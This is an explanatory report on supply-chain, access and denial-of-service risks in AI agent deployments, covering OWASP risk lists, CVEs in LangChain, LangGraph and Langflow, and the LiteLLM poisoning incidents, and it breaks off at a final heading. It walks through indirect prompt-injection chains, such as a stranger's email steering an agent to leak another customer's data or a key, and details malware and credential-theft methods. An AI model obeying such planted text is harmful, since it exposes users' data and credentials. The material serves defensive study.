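# Supply-chain, access and denial-of-service risks in AI agent deployments

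## What is an AI agent made of, and which classic threats apply to it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action, has other software carry it out, and reads the result. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can also search a mailbox, query a database or run commands on a computer. Developers usually build agents with an open-source framework such as LangChain or LangGraph, a library that connects the model to outside functions and data, and add their own instructions and passwords.

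An AI agent is in most respects ordinary software, so someone can tamper with the code it depends on, abuse the access it holds, or use up the computing power it needs. Security engineers knew about these problems long before language models existed. An agent differs from other software in that a model selects the program's next step, based on text that a stranger may have written.

### One request, step by step

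An online retailer might use an assistant with three tools, which are functions or outside services that an agent can call. One fetches messages from the support inbox, one queries the customer database, and one sends replies. A support employee asks the assistant to answer the newest message.

The framework first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The context contains the developers' standing instructions, a description of each tool, the employee's request and any earlier conversation. The framework then sends the context to the model, often over the network to a provider that charges by the token (a word or part of a word).

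The model returns more text, which here names the email tool and the arguments to call it with. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the framework parses the output, finds the named function and runs it. The function logs in to the mail server with a stored key and fetches the message, in which a customer asks where her parcel is.

The framework then appends the email to the context and calls the model again. This time the model returns the name of the database tool and a query for the customer's latest order. The framework runs the query, appends the result and calls the model a third time. The model returns a reply and the name of the sending tool. A fourth call returns a short confirmation for the employee and no tool name, so the framework stops. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the nonprofit software-security foundation OWASP, describes the same design, in which a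 system calls a model repeatedly and uses the output of earlier calls to direct later ones.

One short request has taken four model calls, and each call was longer than the last because the framework resends the accumulated context. If the first context has *c* tokens and every step adds *d* more, then *n* calls send *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added per step, four calls send 14,000 tokens and forty calls send 860,000, about sixty times as many. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the growth in cost but doesn't eliminate it.

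The path touches a good deal of software, several credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right to use a system) and several resources that run out or cost money:

| Step | Software the company must trust | Credential in use | Limited or metered resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework assembles the context | The framework and every package it needs | None, though the process usually holds all those below | Memory and storage |
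| Model chooses an action | The model and the provider's client library | Key for the model service | Tokens sent and received |
| Framework runs the email tools | The mail connector | Mailbox token | The mail provider's request quota |
| Framework runs the database tool | The database driver | Database login | Connections and processor time |

The credentials in the third column belong to the assistant. The customer who wrote the email has none of them, but her text enters the same context as the developers' instructions. Model makers train their models to give the developers' text more weight, but this is a learned tendency that no component on the path enforces the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

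### The threats as they stood before agents

Security engineers traditionally sort harm by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see information, and the assistant breaches it by sending one customer's address to another. Integrity means that data and behavior stay correct, so a changed refund amount in the database violates it. Availability means that the service works when people need it.

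Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, apply these goals to systems built on language models. They include the arguments that a model passes to its tools under integrity, and expensive tool loops under availability. They also add new goals. The most relevant to agents is "agency control", which means that the model cannot exceed the user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organization's policy.

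**Supply-chain compromise** reaches the victim through software the victim chose to install. A program's dependencies are the outside software it needs, including whatever that software needs in turn. Developers fetch them from registries, public stores such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and a single command can bring in dozens of packages by people the developer has never heard of. An attacker who alters one of those packages can then wait for developers to install it. In the best-known case from before agents, intruders slipped a backdoor into official updates of SolarWinds' network-management software, which customers installed in 2020 as routine maintenance. A package with an accidental security flaw also belongs in this category, since everyone who installed it is exposed until they update. In the support assistant, a malicious package would typically run in the same process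 as the framework, where it could reach the mailbox token, the database login and the model key.

**Excessive access** increases the damage when something else goes wrong, though it does no harm by itself. If a programmer connects a web application to its database with an administrator's login to avoid working out which tables the application needs, a flaw in one search form exposes the whole database. OWASP gives a similar example for agents, in which a tool meant only to read data connects under an identity that can also insert, update and delete it.

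**Denial of service** is an attack on availability. In the simplest form, the attacker sends more traffic than the target can handle. Attackers can also send requests that take little computing to send but a lot to process, such as a small compressed file that unpacks into many gigabytes. Cloud services face a further variant called denial of wallet, in which the service scales up to handle the load and stays available, but the victim pays for the extra computing. The support assistant is exposed to all of these, because anyone with its address can send it long emails, and every email triggers paid model calls.

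These attacks require different kinds of access. Natanzi and Tang describe a supply-chain adversary, who can tamper with packages, plug-ins or model files, and an external-content adversary, who controls only something that the system will later read, such as a web page, a support ticket or an email. The second kind of access is far easier to get, since an attacker needs just an email account to send content to the support assistant.

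### Prompt injection, least privilege and the confused deputy

Prompt injection can let an attacker with only an email account manipulate the assistant. Natanzi and Tang define it as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions, and they call it indirect when the content arrives inside a document, web page, email or tool result. People often use "jailbreaking" loosely for the same thing, but it usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. Suppose the customer's message asks about the parcel, then asks the assistant to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The framework appends the whole message to the context. The model may ignore the second request or request a database lookup with the other customer's details, and the developers cannot reliably predict which. OWASP advises designing the surrounding system on the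 assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Least privilege, the oldest such limit, means giving a program only the rights its present task needs. If the assistant's database login can only read the orders table, the database will refuse a request to delete a record, however persuasive the email was. OWASP insists that developers have the downstream system check whether an action is allowed, rather than leave that decision to the model. But the assistant's job includes looking up addresses, so even a login restricted to that job permits the lookup requested in the planted sentence.

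The programmer Norm Hardy named that remaining problem the "confused deputy" in 1988. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a protected billing file. A user who lacked that permission gave the billing file's name as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was the deputy, because it used its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacked them. The support assistant is in the same position. The email's author is not allowed to read the customer database, but the assistant is, so its query passes the database's login check. OWASP recommends that tools act with the rights of the user they serve, which works well when that user makes the request. Here the user is a support employee who can look up every customer, so a query prompted by the stranger's sentence would run with the employee's rights instead of the assistant's.

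### How OWASP names these risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for its Top 10 lists, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as a common baseline in security programs. Two of these lists apply to agents such as the support assistant. In December 2025, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced a list written for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its older list, for applications built on large language models (LLMs), in August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools, memory and downstream consequences.

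| Threat | Agentic list, December 2025 | LLM list, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Excessive access | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| Supply-chain compromise | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| Denial of service and of wallet | No entry by that name; ASI08 Cascading Failures is the nearest | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

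The agentic list splits excessive access into two entries. By Microsoft's definitions, ASI02 covers legitimate tools that an agent chains unsafely or uses on manipulated input, and ASI03 covers inherited credentials and delegated trust. The LLM list has a single entry with three causes. An agent can have too many functions, as when a mail-reading tool can also send. It can have too many permissions on the systems behind its tools, or too much autonomy, so that nobody confirms a high-impact action beforehand. OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarizes a user's mail, much like the running example. A malicious email tricks it into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds. A read-only tool, a read-only mailbox token, or a requirement that a person press "send" would each have stopped the attack.

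The supply-chain entries cover more than software packages. OWASP includes third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that alter a model's behavior), according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the foundation. ASI04 adds agent-specific parts: third-party tools, plug-ins, and the registries and update channels for them.

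Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched every entry in the 2025 edition of the LLM list to an established class of web vulnerability and, where they could, to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software flaw types. The supply-chain entry corresponds to flaws such as downloading code without checking its integrity. Excessive agency corresponds to missing authorization, and unbounded consumption to uncontrolled resource use and excessive iteration. They were looking for the closest match, so finding one proves little about how well the old remedies work. A match was not guaranteed, though, and they found no catalog entry for misinformation. They placed prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks and with older injection flaws such as SQL injection, but the catalog also has a newer entry for the language-model form. Practitioners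 still dispute whether agents need a new kind of security.

The order of the 2026 list deserves some caution. According to Invicti, OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to a set of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. In the foundation's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Prompt injection kept first place only because of the vote, and would have missed the top ten by incident count. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident data are not enough to confirm it, because vulnerability databases mostly record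 flaws in widely used products. A planted email that fools one company's assistant could easily go unrecorded, whether or not anyone was defending against it.

Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and OWASP shifted its emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry. Attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", in wording quoted by Invicti. Models that reason at length before answering and chains of tools both widen the asymmetry. The agentic list has no equivalent entry. ASI08 covers a single fault that spreads across agents and tools until the whole system suffers. Such a fault can take a service down, but the entry does not cover an assistant that works correctly while running up a ruinous bill.

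## Which familiar software flaws appear in agent frameworks?

Agent frameworks have the same kinds of bugs that web developers have been fixing for decades. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found code in LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow that rebuilt trusted objects from data that outsiders supplied, opened files outside the intended folder, pasted user input into database queries and ran programs that anyone could send. The frameworks' developers introduced these flaws by mistake, unlike the malicious code that an attacker adds to a poisoned release.

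Each of these flaws has a CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability, and most have a severity score out of 10.

### Unsafe deserialization in LangChain

A running program keeps its data as objects in memory, and these disappear when the program stops. Serialization turns an object into text that the program can save or send, and deserialization rebuilds the object from that text. LangChain does this with chat messages, prompt templates and other parts of an agent, for example when it stores a conversation, fills a cache or streams a log of the agent's progress.

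The saved text mixes plain data, such as a customer's order details, with descriptions of LangChain objects to rebuild. To tell them apart, LangChain writes each object as a dictionary (a set of named fields) that includes the reserved key "lc". When the loading function finds a dictionary with that key, it treats the other fields as instructions for which object to create and with what settings.

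Plain data can also contain a field called "lc", by accident or because an attacker put it there. The saving functions should therefore escape any dictionary with that field by wrapping it so that the loader treats its contents as plain data, much as a programmer puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside quoted text. LangChain's saving functions didn't do this, so an attacker's dictionary was saved unchanged and the loader later treated it as one of LangChain's own objects.

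CVE-2025-68664, a flaw with a severity score of 9.3, was in langchain-core, the package on which the rest of LangChain depends. Cyata (2025), the security company that reported it, says the bug went unnoticed for two and a half years. The harm happened in the loading code, where an auditor would look, but the mistake was a missing step in the saving code. Cyata counted about 98 million LangChain downloads in a single month. Automated systems constantly reinstall packages, so the number of affected organizations is far smaller, though still large.

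An attacker doesn't need direct access to the saving functions. LangChain stores a model's reply as a message object, which holds the text of the reply and some dictionaries of extra information. The model's output can influence what goes into those dictionaries. According to LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the most common attack uses prompt injection to control these fields. Against the support assistant from the previous section, it would go like this:

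1. A stranger sends an email that persuades the model to produce a dictionary with an "lc" field.
2. The framework stores that dictionary in the extra fields of the model's message.
3. A streaming or logging feature serializes the message without escaping the dictionary.
4. The same feature deserializes the message, and the loader creates whatever object the stranger described.

The advisory lists twelve affected uses, including message history, several caches and two older streaming interfaces. Many developers would never have called the saving and loading functions themselves.

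The most useful object for the attacker was a LangChain "secret", which contains the name of an environment variable. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to a process when it starts, and developers often use them to give a program its passwords and keys. By default, the loader replaced a secret object with the variable's value. An attacker could plant a secret object that named the right variable and make the loader insert the company's model key into the conversation data.

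If the application later displayed that data, the attacker could read the key. Cyata also found a method that works when the attacker never sees a reply. One class in LangChain's package for Amazon's cloud sends a network request as soon as the loader creates it. The planted dictionary could set the request's destination and put an environment variable in one of the headers, which would send the secret to the attacker's server.

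The loader already refused classes from outside an approved set of LangChain packages, so an attacker could not create arbitrary Python objects. Cyata found no way to run code through the loader alone, although a planted Jinja2 template could run code if the application used it afterwards. Neither Cyata nor Tokarev (2026) reported any real attacks that used the flaw. Tokarev, a researcher at the security company Cyera, describes it and two other vulnerabilities in *LangDrained*.

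LangChain released the patch in December 2025, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). To fix the bug, the saving functions now escape any plain dictionary that contains "lc". LangChain also changed three defaults in the loader, which reduces what an attacker could do with a similar bug in the future. By default, the loader now accepts only a short list of core classes unless the developer names others, doesn't read secrets from the environment, and rejects Jinja2 templates.

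Another deserialization flaw in LangChain followed within months. NVD's *CVE-2026-44843* describes older parts of LangChain that explicitly set the loader to allow the full list of classes, overriding the narrow default. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects*, adds that another bug let some dictionaries bypass the new escaping. An attacker could use the flaw to plant forged messages in an agent's stored history, where the model would read them later. LangChain fixed both problems and began retiring the old interfaces. OSV's *CVE-2026-45134* describes a related flaw in LangSmith, LangChain's companion service. When a developer fetched a public prompt, the LangSmith software deserialized it without distinguishing a stranger's prompt from a colleague's.

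The standard fix for this type of bug is to read untrusted input only as plain data in a fixed format, and to rebuild objects only from storage that outsiders cannot influence. The later LangChain advisory supports this approach, since applications that reduced each request to a simple string before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed.

### Path traversal and SQL injection

Path traversal uses a file path to get out of the folder where a program is supposed to stay. Two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so a path with enough of them leads outside. LangChain could load a prompt template from a configuration file that could name other files, such as one with sample questions and answers. The loading functions opened any path it listed, a flaw now known as CVE-2026-34070.

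Tokarev gives the example of a platform where users share prompt templates. An attacker shares a useful-looking template whose "examples" field points to the server's configuration file for Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software. When someone loads the template, LangChain returns the login details in that file as if they were examples. The functions could read only text, JSON and YAML files, but many programs keep their credentials in those formats.

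Tokarev reported the problem on December 3, 2025, and LangChain published a fix on March 26, 2026. The new version rejects paths that contain `..` or start from the top of the file system, unless a developer turns off the check, according to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*.

That check covers only the text of the path, so it can miss a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. A link with a harmless name inside the permitted folder can lead anywhere on the disk. In June 2026, LangChain announced a second group of path flaws, CVE-2026-55443, in an advisory that OSV's *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026) reproduces. The configuration loaders still followed such links. A file-search component for agents checked the folder where a search began, but not the search pattern or the real location of the files it found.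 Other checks compared only the first characters of a path, so permission to read a folder called "reports" would also have covered one called "reports-private".

The standard fix is to find the file's real location, following any links, and confirm that it lies inside the permitted folder before opening it. LangChain adopted this in version 1.3.9. It rated the flaws' severity at only 5.1 and knew of no attacks. They matter here mainly because the hostile path can come from the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-55443* includes "an LLM acting on untrusted input" among the sources. If the support assistant had a file-search tool, a customer's email could cause the model to search outside the permitted folder.

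The third flaw that Tokarev describes is an SQL injection in LangGraph, CVE-2025-67644. LangGraph saves an agent's state, including its messages, in a checkpoint store while the agent works. One version of the store uses the database SQLite and lets an application filter the saved states, for instance by user. If a program builds a query in SQL, the language of database queries, by pasting in text from a user, the database may interpret part of that text as a command.

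The standard fix for injection is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's values separately so that the database never treats a value as part of the command. LangGraph's developers had parameterized the values in a filter but pasted the field names directly into the query. An attacker who could choose a field name could therefore write a condition that was always true and retrieve everyone's conversations. The patch, released six days after Tokarev's report, checks the field names and parameterizes all the values.

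Only applications that let users choose the field name were vulnerable to this attack, and Tokarev notes that developers mostly use the SQLite store for local work and testing. The attacker does not need to go through a model; in Tokarev's example, an employee puts the malicious text in a request to a page that displays past conversations.

### Langflow and the time available for patching

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by dragging components onto a canvas. A developer can publish the result as a "public flow", such as a customer chatbot, that anyone with the link can use without logging in. The server was supposed to run the flow that the developer saved, but it also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor, and a flow can contain Python code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the server ran that code without a sandbox, an isolated environment that would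 have limited the damage, so an attacker could take over the server with one web request.

Researcher Aviral Srivastava found the flaw by following up an earlier one, CVE-2025-3248, which let strangers run code through a part of Langflow meant for checking code. Attackers exploited that earlier flaw in 2025. The developers put the code-checking part behind a login, as Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) describes. In a HackerNoon article, Srivastava explains that they had left open another route to the same dangerous Python function. Requiring a login on that route would not work, because public flows are for people without accounts. The right fix was to ignore the visitor's version of the flow and run only the saved one.

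The cloud-security company Sysdig put vulnerable Langflow servers online as honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attempted attack about 20 hours after the advisory appeared. No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory gave the vulnerable address and explained how to inject code, which was enough to build an attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
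|---|---|
| March 10 | Langflow's developers add a fix to the source code |
| March 17, 20:05 UTC | Langflow publishes the advisory |
| March 18, 16:04 UTC | Sysdig records the first attempted attack |
| March 18, 20:55 UTC | An attacker starts copying environment variables |
| March 25 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| March 26 | Researchers show that a version listed as fixed is still vulnerable |
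| April 8 | CISA's deadline for federal agencies passes |
| April 14 | The fixed version, 1.9.0, reaches the Python registry PyPI |

Srivastava dates the advisory to March 16, which would make the gap closer to two days. The first wave was also small. Sysdig saw six internet addresses in 48 hours, several of which probably belonged to the same operator. Since the targets were decoys, Sysdig's record is good evidence of how quickly attackers arrived but not of how many companies lost data. Langflow's popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub, which Sysdig cites as a sign of many exposed servers, is also weak evidence of how widespread the losses were. The internet-scanning company Censys had found only about 470 reachable Langflow servers in May 2025, according to Help Net Security.

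Sysdig puts the median time organizations take to install a patch at about 20 days. Even a company that installed every security update within a day would have been slightly too late for the first attempt to exploit this flaw. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, used a public exploit to take over version 1.8.2, which NVD and GitHub then listed as fixed. They recommended an unfinished nightly build because no fixed stable version existed yet. The security company Penligent says the stable fix was released on April 14, four weeks after the advisory.

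For those four weeks, administrators who wanted to keep a stable version had to protect the server in other ways. Sysdig advised them to block the vulnerable address or disable public flows, put the server behind a login, and replace any keys it held. These measures take minutes or hours, provided someone knows that the company runs Langflow. Sysdig says data science teams often set up Langflow outside the normal security process. Sysdig also recommends tools that detect suspicious behavior on running servers. It sells such tools, but the attacks it recorded did follow patterns that they look for.

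CISA has also shortened its deadlines. It gave agencies two weeks for CVE-2026-33017 but only three days for another exploited Langflow flaw in July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026).

Many servers remain unpatched even after generous deadlines. In July 2026, *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) reported that attackers were still using the 2025 flaw, more than a year after its patch, to take over servers and use them to flood other websites with traffic. Fast patching would have prevented those infections. Companies therefore need a way to protect a server within hours of a serious advisory, and a reliable routine for installing the fix once it is available. However, a company that installs every new release immediately is also more likely to install one that attackers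 have tampered with.

### How common are these flaws?

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's public advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "langchain", "openai" and "mcp". They found 295 matching advisories, covering 133 packages. The most common flaw type was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. There were 18 cases of path traversal and 11 of SQL injection. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

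They found no new class of coding flaw specific to language models. As with the matching by Singh and colleagues, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because whoever writes an advisory picks the nearest label in the Common Weakness Enumeration. Still, the individual cases in LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow fit their labels well.

The researchers also drew a random sample of 100 advisories on packages related to language models, and two of them independently labeled each one using OWASP's 2025 list of risks. An advisory could have several labels. Supply chain was the most common, applied to 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. The supply-chain figure includes accidental flaws in third-party components, so it is not a count of packages that attackers tampered with.

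In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. They identified 482 Python packages that the code used and 890 known vulnerabilities in those packages. Of the 33 repositories with a file specifying which package versions to install, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version.

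These repositories were for models, not agents, and the 75.8% measures only possible exposure, because a repository may install a package without ever using the faulty part. Liu and colleagues also counted a flexible requirement, such as "version 2 or later", if any version in the range was vulnerable, even though a fresh installation would normally fetch a newer one. Exact version requirements don't have this range problem, but 19.8% of them still pointed to a vulnerable version. Requiring an exact version keeps an installation predictable, but someone has to update the requirement when a flaw becomes public.

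The vulnerabilities had existed for a median of 56.2 months before they were disclosed, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that packages used for language models get less scrutiny. However, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 71% of the vulnerabilities, so the difference may mostly reflect the history of a few large projects.

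The researchers found that when maintainers updated a vulnerable package, they did so a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out. That median excludes maintainers who never updated. Only 9 of the 52 repositories had any security fixes of the kind the researchers looked for, and most of those fixes were in the popular projects. Even 11 days is long compared with the 20 hours the Langflow attackers took, though most vulnerabilities never attract attackers that fast.

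### What agents change

The bugs are old, but hostile data can reach them by a new route. Programmers have long known not to deserialize untrusted data, yet a careful LangChain developer could still have done so because the application itself had just written the data. That data included untrusted model output, which depended on an email from a stranger. The file-search flaw is similar, since the model can supply the dangerous search pattern. Developers reviewing an agent framework therefore have to treat model output, tool results and stored conversations as possible attacker input, even when the data never leaves their own servers.

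Most recorded flaws don't seem to require prompt injection. The attacks on Langflow's public flows and LangGraph's database used ordinary web requests. Shifat and colleagues connected only 18 of their 100 sampled advisories with prompt injection. In seven, they found a full chain: planted text influenced the model, the application failed to check the model's output, and a tool with too much power acted on it. The true share may be higher, because advisories often describe the faulty code without explaining how hostile data could reach it. But a company that guarded only against prompt injection would miss the easier attacks.

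An ordinary bug also does more damage in an agent framework because of the credentials it can expose. Sysdig reports that Langflow servers hold database logins and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, and that the attackers it observed searched for such credentials within hours. Conventional web servers hold passwords too, so the difference is one of degree. But an agent is useful because it connects many services, and developers often put the credentials for all of them in one process.

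The Langflow flaw that CISA listed in July, CVE-2026-55255, combines an old bug with these newer features. The server did not check who owned a flow, so any logged-in user could run someone else's by supplying its ID. Help Net Security reports that an attacker used this to send other people's flows a prompt asking for their API keys. On a server with one owner, the flaw gave the attacker nothing that the public-flow bug didn't already offer. It was more serious on a hosting service with many customers, because the service itself would run the victim's flow with the victim's credentials, bypassing the sandboxes that keep customers apart. Since version 1.9.2, Langflow has applied the standard fix of checking that a user is allowed to run a flow before starting it, so the attacker's prompt never reaches the model.

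## How does a poisoned package get into an agent deployment?

When an attacker publishes a new version of a popular package, developers and automated build systems install it, often within minutes, so the attacker doesn't need to find a bug in the package. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble well-known ones. In 2026, attackers also took over packages that agent developers already relied on, including LiteLLM in March and October and Microsoft's agent-framework in November.

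### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway, a shared server that receives model requests from their applications and forwards them to the right provider. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that developers use to check their software for known vulnerabilities.

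On March 19, 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into official releases of the security scanner Trivy. Microsoft says the group used access left over from an earlier break-in that hadn't been fully cleaned up. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated process that tests, packages and publishes their software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that their script installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying a checksum. The poisoned scanner therefore ran in the same environment as the pipeline's secrets, and according to PyPI it exposed a publishing token.

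On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and they uploaded 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they bypassed the project's release process and never touched its source code on GitHub. A developer who reviewed that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

Both releases contained the same malware but started it differently, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's code and ran when a program loaded that part of the library. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads files ending in `.pth` every time it starts. These files normally list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". The malware therefore ran whenever Python started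 in that environment, even for a script unrelated to LiteLLM.

Once running, it did the following:

1. It collected environment variables, cloud logins, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, build-system secrets and the SSH keys that people use to log in to other machines.
2. It encrypted them so that only the attackers could read them, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.
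3. It installed a background service, which would keep running after someone removed the package.
4. The service regularly checked another address for more programs to run.
5. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it tried to start privileged programs on the rest of the cluster.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found the malware because his computer ran out of memory. Each copy of the malware started a new Python process, which read the `.pth` file and started another copy, until the machine froze. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes this loop as an accident by the attackers. Without that mistake, the release might have stayed online much longer.

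### Why attackers want a model gateway

A gateway must hold a key for every provider it calls. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an intruder can reach on a LiteLLM server: the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers, the administrator's master key, the database login and credentials for agents' tools. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same server. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can therefore collect all these credentials without breaking into each application separately.

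LiteLLM also reaches many people who never chose it. According to *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack*, a developer's blog post, McMahon was trying out a plug-in for the code editor Cursor, and the plug-in installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The LiteLLM team warned users that agent frameworks, orchestration tools and MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) could have installed the malicious version in the same way. The developers of the support assistant from the first section might have checked their own list of packages, not found LiteLLM and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

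### How many installations took the bad release?

PyPI says the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A user first reported them after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the registry and accounts for each part of the delay.

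PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and took the newest. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would be about 258,000 over 152 minutes. PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or 46% of that number. The share is 53% at 15 million installations a week and 39% at 20 million.

This is a rough estimate. The attack happened on a Tuesday, when developers probably install more packages per hour than the weekly average, so the true share may be lower. Some downloads also come from mirrors and security scanners. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a malicious package that a Claude model uploaded to PyPI during a security test. Fifteen real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner.

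Later estimates of the damage are less certain. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Such a link doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000. That is more than three times the number of downloads, so it may include repeated runs, cached copies or victims of TeamPCP's other attacks.

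### Worms that steal publishing rights

The theft at Trivy led to the theft at LiteLLM, and a worm automates this kind of spread. Datadog describes one that TeamPCP released on npm on March 20. It searched each infected machine for npm tokens and looked up which packages each token could publish. It then raised those packages' version numbers, copied their original descriptions and republished them with the worm inside. Anyone who installed one of them could then have their own packages infected.

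A larger wave that began on May 11 infected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official library of the model company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that library. Within 35 minutes on May 19, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with more than 400,000 downloads a month. StepSecurity found no matching releases or build runs in Microsoft's repository, so the attackers must have used stolen credentials to publish directly.

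On June 5, the attackers used a compromised contributor's account to add configuration files to durabletask's GitHub repository. This let them infect developers who hadn't installed anything. Kurmi (2026), also of StepSecurity, reports that the files launched a credential stealer when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. These programs read settings from the project folder, and the settings can include commands to run. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organizations. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* says the full extent of the breach was unclear.

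A package manager's safeguards don't apply to this attack, because the malware arrives with the source code. Developers can protect themselves by opening unfamiliar projects in a sandbox, or by requiring approval before their tools run a project's commands.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after March. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes isolated build environments and temporary credentials. The project also adopted trusted publishing, in which a named build process receives a short-lived token for each release, so nobody has to store a permanent key. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the developers signed their container images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop.

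On October 21, the rebuilt pipeline published a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarizes the project's explanation. In May, someone had accidentally put the master key for an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On October 10, an attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token gave access to every repository.

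The attacker then ran build jobs that stole two engineers' tokens. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

PyPI quarantined the release after about 100 minutes and some 49,000 downloads. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 every 100 minutes. On these figures, about 21% of installations took the malicious version, less than half the share in March. The two counts come from different sources, but both attacks happened on a weekday at nearly the same hour. More users may have started pinning their versions after the first attack.

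### Microsoft's agent-framework

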